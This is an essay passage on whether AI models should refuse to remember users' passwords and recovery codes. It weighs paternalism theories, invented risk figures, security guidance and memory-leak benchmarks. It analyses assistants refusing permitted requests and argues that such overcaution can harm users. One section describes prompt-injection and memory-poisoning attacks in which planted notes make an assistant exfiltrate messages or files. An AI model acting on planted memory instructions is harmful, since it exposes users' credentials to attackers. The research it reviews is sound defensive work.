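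In *Paternalism and Rights*, Groll (2018) gives two cases in which ownership makes the difference. Fatima is losing her hearing from loud concerts but wants to go to another one. In one case, her friend Rob hides her car keys to stop her. In the other, she can only get there in Rob's car, and he hides his own keys. A provider that won't keep passwords on its own servers resembles Rob hiding his own keys. A filter on a programmer's own laptop that blocked notes containing passwords, and that the programmer couldn't switch off, would be more like Rob hiding Fatima's keys.

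A failure to help isn't always interference. Birks (2021) points out in *Sex, Love, and Paternalism* that if it were, almost everyone would be wronging almost everyone else all the time, because people have so many wishes that others could help with.

Some refusals do interfere with the user's choices because the assistant makes them deceptively. An assistant that replies "Got it" but doesn't save the code has deceived the user, who may then throw away the paper copy. An assistant also deceives the user if it claims that it cannot store codes when its developer has only told it not to.

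The condition about consent depends on more than the user's current request, because people can consent in advance. If a user once chose a setting that said "Never save my passwords, even if I ask", refusing would carry out the user's own decision. Groll makes a similar point about a professor who requires students to hand in drafts for their own good. The students gave the professor some authority to do this by joining the class. It's difficult to argue that users have similarly authorised an assistant to refuse, because the main providers don't publish whether their assistants will save a password.

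The last condition depends on why the provider refuses. Even if the provider refuses only for the user's good, an honest refusal to store something on its own servers probably isn't paternalistic by Dworkin's definition, because it doesn't clearly interfere with anything. The refusal comes closer to being paternalistic if the user has no other practical way to keep the code.

### Shiffrin's broader account

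Seana Shiffrin, another philosopher, doesn't require interference. Groll quotes her definition in full. On her account, A's behaviour towards B, which can be an omission, is paternalistic if:

- A aims to have, or to avoid having, an effect on B or on the area of life that is legitimately B's to run.
- A's judgement or agency takes the place of B's.
- The matter concerns B's own interests or is legitimately under B's control.
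- A acts on the grounds that A's judgement or agency is better than B's in some respect, or is as likely to be.

If a developer forbids an assistant to save passwords because the developer thinks users are bad at choosing where to keep them, it is replacing the users' judgement with its own. Whose decision this is remains the point most open to dispute, because users are entitled to choose where they keep a recovery code, but a company is also entitled to choose what it holds on its servers.

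Shiffrin argues that people can act within their own rights and still be paternalistic, if their only motive is disrespect for someone's ability to run their own affairs. For example, Rob may do what he likes with his car, but many people would call it paternalistic if he hid the keys to protect Fatima's hearing. Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights*, agrees that Rob interferes with Fatima's agency, because choices about her hearing are hers. Sheintul suggests that decisions about health, relationships and personal possessions, among other things, plausibly belong to the person concerned. Decisions about a user's mailbox would seem to belong to the user for the same reason.

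By Birks's reasoning, refusing because the assistant's memory is insecure can be paternalistic, even if the provider is right about the memory. The provider might reply that it claims to know more only about its own product, not about the user's interests, but Birks rejects a similar defence. In his example, a painter wants to enter a portrait of a friend in a competition. The friend thinks he is too unattractive for the picture to win, so he refuses to sit, purely for the painter's sake. Birks thinks this is still paternalistic, although the friend's judgement is about his own face.

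The comparison with Rob's keys is imperfect, though, because Fatima had no other way to reach the concert, while most users who can't save a code in an assistant can keep it in many other places. The refusal replaces their judgement about one storage place but leaves them free to choose any other, so even on Shiffrin's account it is usually only mildly paternalistic.

Philosophers also disagree about whether behaviour like Rob's violates a right. Groll thinks it does, because he argues that competent adults have a right that others not act solely or mainly for their good without their authorisation. On that view, a refusal made purely for the user's good wrongs the user, whoever owns the server. Sheintul objects that giving a colleague a birthday book they would enjoy would then infringe the right. She thinks that if paternalism violates a right, it is the right not to have others take over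 one's legitimate decisions. Her view seems more plausible, and it weakens the complaint against a refusal when the user can easily store the credentials elsewhere.

### Why the provider refuses

On either definition, whether a refusal is paternalistic can depend on the reason for it. Cornell (2015), in *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, gives the example of a host who serves no dessert. This seems quite paternalistic if the host thinks the guests are getting a little overweight, but it isn't if the host is short of money.

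A provider that refuses only because a breach could bring legal claims is protecting itself, which may be selfish but isn't paternalistic on Dworkin's or Shiffrin's account. Refusing because a thief who got into the user's email could defraud the user's friends isn't paternalistic either, since the provider would be protecting the friends.

Developers might also dislike the idea of their own product leaking someone's password. Birks discusses a boxer, Bruno, who stops a fight because he doesn't want to permanently injure his opponent, Mike, who wants to continue. Bruno is being paternalistic if he mainly cares about Mike's welfare, but not if he mainly cares about what sort of person he would become.

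A company that refuses to save passwords because it could be liable for leaks is protecting itself, but the liability law could still be paternalistic. A legislature might have passed it partly to protect people who knowingly ask companies to save their passwords. Dworkin makes this point about a ban on manufacturing cigarettes. The ban restricts manufacturers, but its basic justification is to protect smokers who accept the risk. He calls this impure paternalism because the rule restricts more people than it protects.

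Companies rarely have only one reason for making an assistant refuse to remember passwords. The security team may worry about users, the lawyers about legal claims and the product managers about bad publicity. Cornell describes the same mix of motives behind laws that require motorcycle helmets. Some legislators may vote for such a law to protect riders, others to cut health costs and others because a helmet manufacturer gave them money. He thinks it is hopeless to look for a single intention behind the law.

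Cornell's own theory is that an action is paternalistic if it appears to help someone while implying that they don't know what is good for them, and that it is objectionable to the extent that this implication is insulting. Because paternalism on this view depends on what an action expresses, a provider can be paternalistic by accident. If its lawyers ban the assistant from remembering passwords because they fear legal claims, and the assistant tells users that the ban is "for your own security", users will reasonably take it as a comment on their judgement.

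An accurate explanation may keep a refusal from insulting users. "This memory isn't built to protect passwords, so we don't keep anyone's" is about the product, whereas "You shouldn't store passwords here" is about the user. But a different justification doesn't always help. Cornell thinks a helmet law remains paternalistic even if its supporters cite health costs, because it still implies that riders will choose badly. Users might hear a similar implication in "We can't afford the claims if you lose your money."

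Offering an alternative can also sound condescending. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies how language models word refusals, includes a category for proposing another action and presenting it as better than the user's request. An assistant that declines to remember a credential and recommends a password manager could easily do this. Asking first what tools the user already has for storing credentials would soften the implied criticism.

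*PsychoSafe* (2026) treats a refusal as a social interaction that can affect the user's autonomy and sense of being understood. Psychologically informed instructions improved the overall quality of models' refusals by 28.1% over a generic baseline. That is encouraging for developers who have to refuse some requests, but a better-worded refusal still doesn't let the user decide whether the assistant keeps a password.

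### Mill's bridge and one clear warning

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill imagines someone about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thinks others should warn him and let him decide, because nobody else can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill makes exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to think clearly.

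The example is the usual starting point for soft paternalism, the view that one may interfere with adults only to make sure they are acting knowingly and voluntarily. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop people who know exactly what they are doing.

Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, gave the fullest defence of the soft view. In the notes to *Legal Paternalism* (1971), he prefers a reading of Mill that gives people an absolute right to make mistakes that don't directly affect anyone else. In his later work, which Arneson examines in detail in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, he argues for protecting choices that are "voluntary enough". A choice can fall short because of coercion, a factual mistake, faulty reasoning or an emotional state that hinders clear thinking. How voluntary it must be depends on how large the possible harm is and whether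 it is reversible.

Feinberg was writing about what the criminal law may prohibit, and Arneson doubts that he settled how private individuals should treat each other. Applying Feinberg's view to an assistant extends it beyond criminal law, but it fits fairly well because an assistant also has to decide whether to act on a choice that may rest on a mistake.

An assistant has time to give a warning, unlike the person at the bridge. Some users think that its memory ends with the chat, so they haven't knowingly chosen to have a code kept for years. Before saving a code, the assistant could explain that the note will outlast the chat, name the risks and ask the user to confirm.

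If the user seems to understand the warning and still wants the code saved, a soft paternalist should let the assistant save it. The warning itself is hard to object to. Dworkin says a warning label on a cigarette packet doesn't interfere with any smoker's liberty or autonomy.

Repeated warnings, however, can be paternalistic. Cornell compares two husbands whose wives work too much. One cancels his wife's Friday meetings without asking and takes her sailing. The other never forces anything, but he hides her phone where she will forget it, delays passing on messages from work and gets their daughter to call and say she misses her. Cornell thinks the second husband behaves worse, because his constant small interventions imply that his wife can't run her own life. An assistant that warned a user every time the code came up would imply something similar about the user.

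Soft paternalism doesn't permit permanently barring informed adults from a choice, or allow an assistant to refuse because the user will probably regret the decision. Arneson gives the example of young people who start smoking even though they know that older smokers tend to wish they hadn't. For Feinberg, the later regret doesn't make the present choice any less voluntary. A user who has heard the warning and still prefers convenience to safety is in the same position.

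Dworkin also distinguishes mistakes about means from disagreements about ends. His "weak paternalism" allows interference only when someone's method is likely to defeat their own aim. For example, a user who saves the recovery code for their email account in an assistant that they can open only through that account wants to avoid a lockout, but may be unable to reach the code if one happens. The assistant should point this out. But if the user has another copy and just wants a convenient spare, they aren't making a mistake.

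### A provider can't check everyone

The best reply in favour of a ban is that Mill's example involves one traveller and one person who can speak to him, while a company with hundreds of millions of users can't find out what each of them understands. Many people agree to warnings without reading them, and the company can't tell whether someone who says "yes, I understand" really does. It can either let some people take a serious risk by mistake or stop everyone, including those who know what they are doing.

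Being unable to tell users apart doesn't by itself show which of these is better. Dworkin considers a similar problem for governments. If paternalism usually does more harm than good and nobody can identify the exceptions, someone who judges rules by their overall results should reject a general rule of paternalism. The same reasoning supports a ban on saving passwords only if saving them on request usually does more harm than good and the provider can't identify the exceptions. Whether saving them usually does more harm than good depends on how often each kind of mistake happens and how much harm it does.

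The provider can often tell a Wi-Fi password from a seed phrase, and it can ask more questions when more is at stake. Before saving a seed phrase, it could ask the user to explain what would happen if someone else saw it. People who had clicked through the warning without reading it would probably struggle to answer. Some would look up the answer and carry on, but they would have read about the risk first.

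Another defence of a ban is that users would agree to it in advance if they knew enough about the risks and about themselves. Dworkin describes such an argument for seat belts, based on people knowing that they tend to give too little weight to future benefits. Many users might accept a rule that no assistant ever stores a seed phrase, but they are much less likely to all agree to one that covers the café's Wi-Fi password.

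A provider could instead admit that its ban is hard paternalism and defend it anyway. Arneson thinks hard paternalism can be right. He argues that paternalistic interferences range from a seat belt law to a government that dictates everyone's religious life, and that it is "fanaticism" to reject them all whatever the consequences. A ban on saving passwords in one product is closer to a seat belt law, because users can keep them elsewhere. Such a small restriction might be worth it if it prevented large losses.

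This defence depends on evidence in a way that some objections to it don't. In an earlier essay, *Paternalism*, Dworkin finds two kinds of argument in Mill. One is utilitarian and can establish only a presumption against interference, which evidence of large benefits could overcome. The other rests on the absolute value of free choice, so showing that a ban saved people money wouldn't be enough to answer it. Dworkin thinks even the second kind permits some paternalism.

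### Five hard cases

The table covers cases where the assistant refuses honestly and the provider's only aim is to protect whoever a leak would harm. The last column shows what Mill's and Feinberg's views suggest the assistant may do.

| Request | Whose choice? | Paternalistic for Dworkin? | Paternalistic for Shiffrin? | Mill and Feinberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save an employer's API key | The employer's | No; it protects the employer from the employee's choice | No; the employee doesn't control the matter | Refuse unless the employer allows it |
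| Save a partner's password | The partner's | No, unless the partner has agreed and refusing counts as interference | Only if the partner has agreed | Refuse unless the partner has agreed |
| Save a PIN for someone with early dementia | That person's, if they understand the decision | Yes, if refusing counts as interference | Yes, if they are competent to decide | Check understanding, then save |
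| Save a seed phrase for life savings | The owner's | Yes, if refusing counts as interference | Yes | Check very carefully, then save |
| Save an expired password | The user's | Yes, if refusing counts as interference | Yes | Ask at most one question, then save |

A warning is of little use when an employee asks the assistant to remember an employer's key, because the employee can't accept a risk on the employer's behalf. The assistant should ask whether the employer allows keys to be stored in the assistant's memory. If the employer does, a provider that still refuses is overriding the employer's judgement about its own key, which might be paternalistic towards the employer. On Shiffrin's account, it would also be paternalistic to refuse mainly because the employee might get into trouble, since employees can normally decide for themselves whether to risk their jobs.

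Groll thinks that people in close relationships give each other limited permission, often unspoken, to look after one another. If a user asks an assistant to keep their partner's password, that permission could cover a spare copy for a partner who is always losing it, but not a copy used to read the partner's messages. The assistant usually can't tell which is happening, and the partner can't object to a request they don't know about. This is a good reason to treat a shared streaming password more leniently than the password to a partner's email. If the partner has agreed to the copy and the provider refuses for the partner's own good, the provider is overriding the partner's choice rather than the user's.

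A diagnosis of early dementia doesn't settle whether someone can decide to have an assistant keep their PIN. They may understand that a relative or a caller could get the PIN from the assistant, and still want it kept for days when their memory is worse. Shiffrin doesn't count it as paternalism to protect an adult who isn't competent to decide. Dworkin's definition has no such exception, although he could regard the protection as justified.

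The person may also be choosing on behalf of a future self who will understand less. On Feinberg's view, people have authority over their own futures, so a decision made with a clear mind now deserves respect later. Refusing could take away one of the person's few ways to plan for dementia. But a later request to repeat the PIN may come when the person can no longer recognise a fraudster. The assistant could ask at the start whether a trusted relative should hold the PIN instead, or help check any later request. It would have to ask everyone this rather than guess who has dementia.

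A ban is easiest to defend for a seed phrase, because the loss could be enormous and nobody can undo it. Feinberg would demand much better evidence that the owner understands the risk and has thought about it. *Liberty-Limiting Principles and Justifications for Law*, a set of university teaching notes, describes his view that some risks are so unreasonable that one may presume the person isn't choosing voluntarily, and intervene until they show otherwise. A provider could reasonably wait a day and ask the owner again.

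But a provider could easily misuse that presumption by treating every choice it disagrees with as involuntary. Feinberg himself warned that perfectly rational people can have desires that other rational people find unreasonable. If the owner passes every check and still insists, a soft paternalist has to accept the choice. Someone who would refuse even then should accept Arneson's view that hard paternalism is sometimes justified. The case for refusing is stronger if a family depends on the savings, because the owner isn't the only person who could lose them.

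Refusing to remember an expired password protects nobody if the password no longer opens anything. The refusal can still be paternalistic, because both definitions depend on what the provider believes, and a provider can be wrong about what is good for someone. People do reuse old passwords, though, or change only the last digit, so the assistant could sensibly ask, "Do you still use this, or anything like it, somewhere else?" The user may also have a good reason for the request, such as an old backup that opens only with that password. Refusing would do little harm to most users, but anyone who needs to open such a backup could lose its contents.

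## Does refusing make the user safer?

Whether a refusal protects the user depends on what the user does instead. Printing a recovery code and putting it in a drawer is probably somewhat safer than having the assistant remember it, but typing it into an email draft may be somewhat less safe.

Whether refusing makes the user safer depends on how the assistant's memory compares with the place where the user would otherwise keep the credential. In either place, someone else could get hold of it, or the user could fail to find it when they need it. A refusal can make theft less likely while making a lockout more likely.

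### Weighing exposure against lockout

Let *p* be the chance in a given year that someone else obtains the credential, and *L* the user's loss if they do. Let *q* be the chance in a given year that the owner needs the credential and can't get it, and *C* the cost of that lockout. The subscript *m* stands for the assistant's memory and *a* for the alternative. The user's expected loss per year is

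*p*ₘ*L* + *q*ₘ*C* if the assistant saves the credential, and

*p*ₐ*L* + *q*ₐ*C* if it refuses.

Refusing makes the user safer only if the first sum is larger, which rearranges to

(*p*ₘ − *p*ₐ)*L* > (*q*ₐ − *q*ₘ)*C*.

The left side is what the user gains because fewer people can get at the credential, and the right side is what the user loses because it is harder to find.

All the figures in this table are invented to show how the comparison works. In the last column, the user saves the code in a draft in an old second email account, whose password they reuse elsewhere.

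| | Wi-Fi password; alternative is a card by the router | Recovery code; alternative is paper at home | Recovery code; alternative is an email draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*ₘ | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| *p*ₐ | 0.5% | 0.2% | 2% |
| *L* | $20 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| *q*ₘ | 2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| *q*ₐ | 10% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| *C* | $10 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| (*p*ₘ − *p*ₐ)*L* | $0.10 | $16 | −$20 |
| (*q*ₐ − *q*ₘ)*C* | $0.80 | $2 | $2 |
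| Effect of refusing, per year | Costs the user $0.70 | Saves the user $14 | Costs the user $22 |

Refusing to remember the Wi-Fi password does slight harm that nobody would notice. With the recovery code, refusing helps one user and hurts another, depending only on where the code ends up.

On these figures, banning all users from saving recovery codes lowers their average loss only if fewer than about 39% of those refused choose the draft. If half of them do, the ban costs users an average of $4 a year. If the assistant suggests paper and this lowers the share to a fifth, the ban saves them about $7 a year. This is the best argument for *redirect* over a bare refusal, although it assumes that people follow the suggestion.

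The $14 saving also assumes that the user replaces the code or deletes the chat, because otherwise the code remains in the transcript. If the transcript alone carried a yearly risk of 0.5%, *p*ₐ for the paper user would rise to 0.7% and the saving would shrink to $4.

Saving the code in a draft in the mailbox it unlocks is harder to judge. An intruder who can read the draft is already in the mailbox, so the code adds less harm. It mainly gives the intruder a way back in after the owner changes the password. But an owner who is locked out of the mailbox can't read the draft either, unless another device is still signed in.

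A thief who gets a cryptocurrency seed phrase can take everything in the wallet, and an owner who loses the phrase and has no working device also loses everything. *L* and *C* are therefore equal and cancel out, so refusing helps only if *p*ₘ + *q*ₘ is greater than *p*ₐ + *q*ₐ. If the alternative is paper, this means memory must be more likely to leak the phrase than paper is to get lost, burnt or stolen. A large balance makes the choice more important but doesn't by itself favour refusing.

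### Stolen accounts and shared chats

The simplest way for a stranger to read a saved code is to sign in as the user. NCSC's *Using passwords to protect your devices & data* (2023) lists the usual ways criminals get passwords: they try passwords stolen in company breaches on other accounts, guess obvious ones, or trick people into revealing them. All of these could work against an assistant account too.

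This is probably a large part of *p*ₘ, but security tests of memory tend to leave it out. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), for example, does not model how an attacker gains access to an account. Refusing gives limited protection here, because an intruder who can open the saved memories can usually also open the old chats, where the user typed the password.

Saved notes are also available in more places than they used to be. On 25 August 2026, Anthropic extended Claude's chat memory to Cowork, where Claude carries out tasks as an agent. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026) reports that users can pause or erase the memory, but can't turn it off for Cowork alone. A code that Claude saved during a chat could therefore be available to it later, while it works with the user's files and connected apps. Unlike a drawer, Claude's memory can gain new features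 after the user saves a code, so an estimate of *p*ₘ that was right at the time may be too low a year later.

The best-known leak of credentials from an assistant came from chats that users had shared. In July 2026, Reddit users found that a particular Google search brought up a long list of Claude conversations. Some reportedly contained cryptocurrency wallet keys (Nolan, 2026, *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*). The leak affected only chats whose owners had used the "share" button, which copies a conversation to its own web address. People normally send that address to one person or a small group. Anthropic said that it doesn't give search engines lists of these addresses and that nobody can guess them, but that shared chats are public and other services may archive them. The search soon stopped working, though many of the links stayed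 live.

Similar leaks had already happened to ChatGPT and Grok. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had indexed over 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations, even though users had to opt in and OpenAI had warned them that the chats could appear in search results. Nolan puts the number at almost 100,000. Either figure suggests that a clear on-screen warning doesn't stop people from publishing things they would rather keep private, which is a reason to worry about letting assistants save passwords after a warning.

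But these leaks have little bearing on whether to refuse. They exposed transcripts, which contain the code whether or not the assistant saved it. A shared link doesn't give access to the rest of the account, so a code that existed only as a saved memory would have stayed private unless Claude had repeated it in a chat that the user then shared. The risk adds roughly the same amount to *p*ₘ and *p*ₐ and mostly cancels out.

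### Memories in the wrong context

Even without an attacker, an assistant can also reveal a saved note by mentioning it where it doesn't belong. Two benchmarks measure this for personal facts.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, gave 18 models 4 to 16 memories about an invented user, then asked a question to which some of the memories were irrelevant. A judging model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for inappropriate use of the memories, and a score of 3 or more counted as a failure. Each model answered each question three times and failed the question if any of the three answers failed. Across 200 such questions, failure rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3, with a median of 53%.

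These failure rates come from an automated search for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so they don't estimate how often memories leak in everyday use. When the team randomly swapped the memories between questions, failure rates fell to between a half and a twelfth of their original levels. The answers also went to the user, who already knows their own recovery code. It would be alarming for an assistant to mention the code in a reply about holiday plans, but that would expose the code only if someone else saw the screen or the user passed the reply on.

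*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the danger because it tested models writing messages to other people, such as a doctor, an employer or a landlord. The models had about 147 personal facts in memory for each of ten invented users, and a fact could be necessary in one message and inappropriate in another. The team used GPT-5 to label the facts from the viewpoint of three kinds of people, from very private to unconcerned, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed.

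Each model wrote every message five times. GPT-4o revealed the smallest share of the facts it should have left out, with 14.8% appearing at least once, and Qwen-3 32B revealed the largest, at 69.1%. But GPT-4o also included only 44% of the facts that its messages needed. Telling models to respect privacy didn't solve the problem, because they tended to share everything or nothing.

The leaks also built up with use. GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the facts inappropriately after one task and 9.6% after 40, and the figure reached 25.1% when it did every task five times. Mireshghallah and colleagues explain that if a model reveals a fact with probability *r* on each attempt, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For a busy user, *p*ₘ can therefore be substantial even when *r* is tiny. If an assistant had a 1 in 10,000 chance (another invented figure) of including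 a code in any message it wrote, it would have a 9.5% chance of leaking the code at least once over 1,000 messages.

The true rate for credentials may be much lower than that. Neither benchmark includes passwords or codes, and the models in *CIMemories* mostly erred by recognising which area of life a message was about but sharing too much from it. A recovery code is irrelevant to nearly every message. The exception is a message to someone who claims to be from technical support, where the code looks relevant and sending it could be disastrous.

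Developers can reduce this risk by having the assistant retrieve fewer notes. When Pulipaka and colleagues passed on only memories that closely matched the question, average leakage fell from 50% to zero at the strictest setting, but the failure rate on questions that needed a memory rose from 20% to 97%. The filter therefore lowered *p*ₘ but raised *q*ₘ. This trade-off might be smaller for credentials than for other notes, because users will usually ask for a credential by name, and software could withhold it until then.

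Both teams tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### Hidden instructions and planted memories

Emails, web pages and documents may contain prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant for an AI assistant that reads them. An assistant with persistent memory may save such an instruction as though it were a note about the user. The instruction can then take effect weeks later, after the email or page is gone.

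*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested a delayed attack on a simulated email assistant with four kinds of memory. An attacker's email planted an instruction to send the attacker the user's message when the user later discussed money, health, tax, legal matters or identity documents. Even after 100 ordinary sessions, the attack succeeded in up to 85% of cases with GPT-5-mini and 100% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Four defences reduced the success rate to between 0 and 5% in most setups, though some also stopped the assistant from doing useful work.

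This attack leaks the message the user is typing at the time, not the notes saved earlier. Someone who types a recovery code into a compromised assistant could have it stolen before the assistant can refuse to save it. The attack is a reason not to type credentials into an assistant that can send email, whatever its policy on saving them.

A planted memory could also change how the assistant handles information it already holds. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka and colleagues tested 700 pairings of a document with an attacker's goal and found that success depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 false memories aimed at the assistant's actions. In end-to-end tests with a separate memory manager, the assistant behaved as the attacker wanted in 41.0 to 73.9% of conversations. One example is a false note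 that the user always wants exported files sent to a certain address. If the assistant believed the note, it could expose any code in those files.

Chen and colleagues followed malicious content through 310 cases in 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. The content survived in memory in 84.2% of cases, and in 59.6% of those it caused the harm that the team had defined for the case. It therefore caused that harm in about 50% of all cases. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a success rate overstates the danger if it counts only the attacks that got past an earlier stage.

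The benchmark measures what happens once malicious content has reached the agent, so even a 50% success rate is not a yearly risk. Estimating *p*ₘ also requires knowing how often assistants encounter such content and how often attackers want saved credentials. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1 in 200 users encounters an attack in a given year, half of the attacks work, and a tenth of the successful attacks target credentials. The yearly risk would then be 0.025%, which would add 50 cents to the expected loss on a recovery code worth $2,000 to a thief.

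The actual figures could be much higher or lower. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) reviews such research and concludes that it justifies treating memory as a security boundary but doesn't establish how common the failures are in deployed systems. The risk also depends heavily on what the assistant can do. There is almost none with a chat assistant that can't open web pages or send anything, but a good deal with an agent that has access to someone's mailbox.

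### When the user asks the assistant to forget

If a user meant to save a door code only until Sunday but the assistant can't delete it, the user faces a risk they didn't agree to, because someone could still obtain the code years later. At a hypothetical rate of 1% a year, the chance of that happening is about 5% over five years.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, built the most demanding test of deletion so far. They wrote 50 long dialogues in which an invented user reveals facts over many sessions and makes 135 requests to forget some of them. Each dialogue has a twin in which small talk replaces the requests. A system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it could recall the fact in the twin, so a system that never stored anything can't score well. To pass a request completely, a system has to:

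- recall the fact in the twin dialogue
- stop giving it once the user has asked it to forget
- withstand five kinds of attempt to extract it
- still be able to learn a new fact of the same type
- keep the facts that the user didn't ask it to forget.

The team tested six memory systems with up to three language models each. They also tested two of the models without a memory system, giving them the whole conversation instead. No combination passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed none.

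The standard is strict because one wrong answer fails the whole request, but the systems also did poorly on the separate parts. When the team asked directly about a fact after the request to forget it, the memory systems answered correctly 7.1 to 40.6% of the time. Goel and colleagues also found that most of the systems they tested erased nothing.

Often the request didn't remove anything from the stored notes. One of the six systems cannot delete anything, so it stores "please forget that" alongside everything else the user has said. Another compresses each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edits them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agent memory, describes a related problem in which a fact can survive in a summary that the software wrote before the user asked to delete it.

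Memory systems can also delete too much. When tested with one model, LangMem deleted facts that no request had mentioned, including the user's street address, and kept only 20% of the unrelated facts that the test checked. A user who asked such a system to forget an old door code might also lose a recovery code, and not find out until they needed it. Unreliable deletion can therefore raise *q*ₘ as well as *p*ₘ.

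Xie and colleagues used invented dialogues to test memory systems that developers can install, not the memory built into ChatGPT or Claude. Those products also let users delete notes through a settings page, which may work better than asking the assistant to delete them in a chat.

Users can often work around unreliable deletion of a stored credential by replacing it. On the two stronger models, every system in the test usually gave the new value after a user replaced a fact, although the old value tended to resurface under pressure. That matters for a home address the user wants hidden, but hardly matters for an old recovery code that the email service has cancelled.

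### Where the credential goes instead

Much less is known about *p*ₐ and *q*ₐ. None of the studies above followed people whose assistant refused to save a password, so the best guide is older research on how people respond to security rules in general.

In *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), Anne Adams and Angela Sasse argued that employees who broke their organisation's password rules often did so because the rules demanded too much. People who had to manage many changing passwords wrote them down or chose weak ones, which undid the security the rules were supposed to provide. Users could respond the same way when an assistant refuses to remember a password, as the NCSC expected them to when websites blocked pasting.

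The average person still has 170 passwords to manage, according to an expert quoted in Woollacott's *The NCSC wants you to start using password managers and passkeys*.

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, went further in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), arguing that it is often rational to ignore security advice because everyone has to make the effort to follow it, while the harm it prevents falls on a few. The formula leaves out the user's time. On the invented figures, putting a recovery code on paper rather than in memory saves $14 a year. If finding a printer and a safe place takes half an hour, and the user values an hour at $30, that time is worth $15, more than the first year's saving. A user who types the code into the nearest text box may therefore be acting sensibly.

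Consumer advice suggests that some alternatives to storing passwords with an assistant are safer than others. Which?, a British consumer organisation, recommends against writing passwords down, but considers a secure list of strong, unique ones better than using the same weak password everywhere. It advises people who must keep a list to lock it in a safe or a secure drawer. It also warns against keeping passwords on an unencrypted USB stick, because anyone who plugs the stick into a computer may be able to read them. A refusal that leads someone to use such a USB stick instead of an assistant has probably not made them safer.

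Better alternatives, such as password managers, can also lock users out. IDCARE's *Password Managers* warns that people who lose their recovery key and forget their master password often can't get back into their password manager, which would mean losing every login stored in it. CyberAlert's *Password managers*, which reproduces NCSC advice, notes that the manager can't hold its own master password and suggests writing that one down and storing it safely. So even someone who uses a password manager may have to keep one important password on paper or find somewhere else to put it.

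### What NIST, the NCSC and OWASP recommend

The main security guidance favours several alternatives to an assistant's memory, though none of it was written with that choice in mind.

NIST's digital identity guidelines set requirements for the services that people log in to, and they allow for users recording their passwords. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* describes a password as something the user has "either memorized or recorded". Under the guidelines, services must let people use password managers and autofill, and should let them paste passwords, which the NCSC also urges. NIST's reason is that password managers make people more likely to choose strong passwords, particularly if the manager generates them. This suggests that a refusal is most likely to make users safer when it leads them to start using a password manager.

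NIST gives more specific advice about recovery codes. It recommends keeping saved codes offline, which on any ordinary reading would rule out an assistant's memory, though it would also rule out a password manager that syncs between devices. The service that issues a code has to store it in hashed form, a scrambled version that the service can use to check the code but can't feasibly turn back into the code. An assistant that saved the code would therefore hold a readable copy of something that even the service that issued it can't read.

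Two other NIST rules affect the size of the risks. A service must notify the owner whenever someone recovers the account, which reduces *L* if the owner sees the message in time. Services can also let people name trusted contacts who receive a recovery code when one is needed, which lowers the chance of a lockout without anybody having to store a code for years. An assistant that declines to save a code could ask whether the user's email service offers this option.

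In its advice to the public, the NCSC is more relaxed than Which? about writing passwords on paper. It says that writing them down is fine if people keep them "somewhere safe, and out of sight", and that browsers and password manager apps are safe places too, except for a browser on a shared computer outside the home. Both organisations would accept a locked drawer, so they differ less than they appear to. Which advice is better depends on who else lives in the house. The NCSC's 2023 guidance doesn't mention AI assistants, so readers can't tell from it whether an assistant that offers to remember things counts as a kind of password manager.

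OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, comes closest to addressing the subject. In its 2025 list of the main risks in applications built on language models, it tells developers not to put credentials in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts, because users may be able to extract them. Assistants often put saved memories there too, and a credential saved that way would be in a place OWASP considers unfit for secrets.

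However, OWASP's reason only partly applies here. OWASP wants to keep a developer's secrets from the application's users, but a saved recovery code belongs to the user, who should be able to retrieve it. The advice does apply when an outsider tricks the model into revealing its prompt, or when people share an assistant, such as one on a family tablet, and the person asking for the code may not be the one who saved it.

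## How to test whether an assistant is consistent

The main providers don't publish whether their assistants will save a password, so the only way to find out is to ask the assistants to save one. One attempt isn't enough, because an assistant might save a recovery code when a user writes "remember this" but refuse when the user writes "please keep this safe for me", or respond differently to the same words on different days.

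An assistant is consistent if its behaviour changes when its stated policy calls for a change, and not otherwise. A consistent assistant behaves differently when something that matters under the policy changes, such as the type of credential, whose it is or whether the user explicitly asked, but not when the only change is in something like the wording, the language, the device or the user's politeness.

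The assistant's policy determines which changes in a test should affect its answer. Switching devices normally shouldn't, but Anthropic's rules for older versions of Claude's mobile app are stricter about sensitive topics, so a stricter answer there would be consistent with the policy.

A consistent assistant may still have a bad policy. If a company had a policy of saving seed phrases and refusing Wi-Fi passwords, an assistant that always followed it would be consistent. But inconsistency is a fault under any policy, because users can't plan around an assistant when they don't know what it will do.

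The table shows what should happen under each of the three main positions when a tester changes one thing about the request "Remember that my email recovery code is 7730 4821".

| Change to the request | Always refuse | Honour the request | Redirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask more politely, or in Spanish | Still refuses | Still saves | Still offers another way |
| Claim to work in security | Still refuses | Still saves | Still offers another way |
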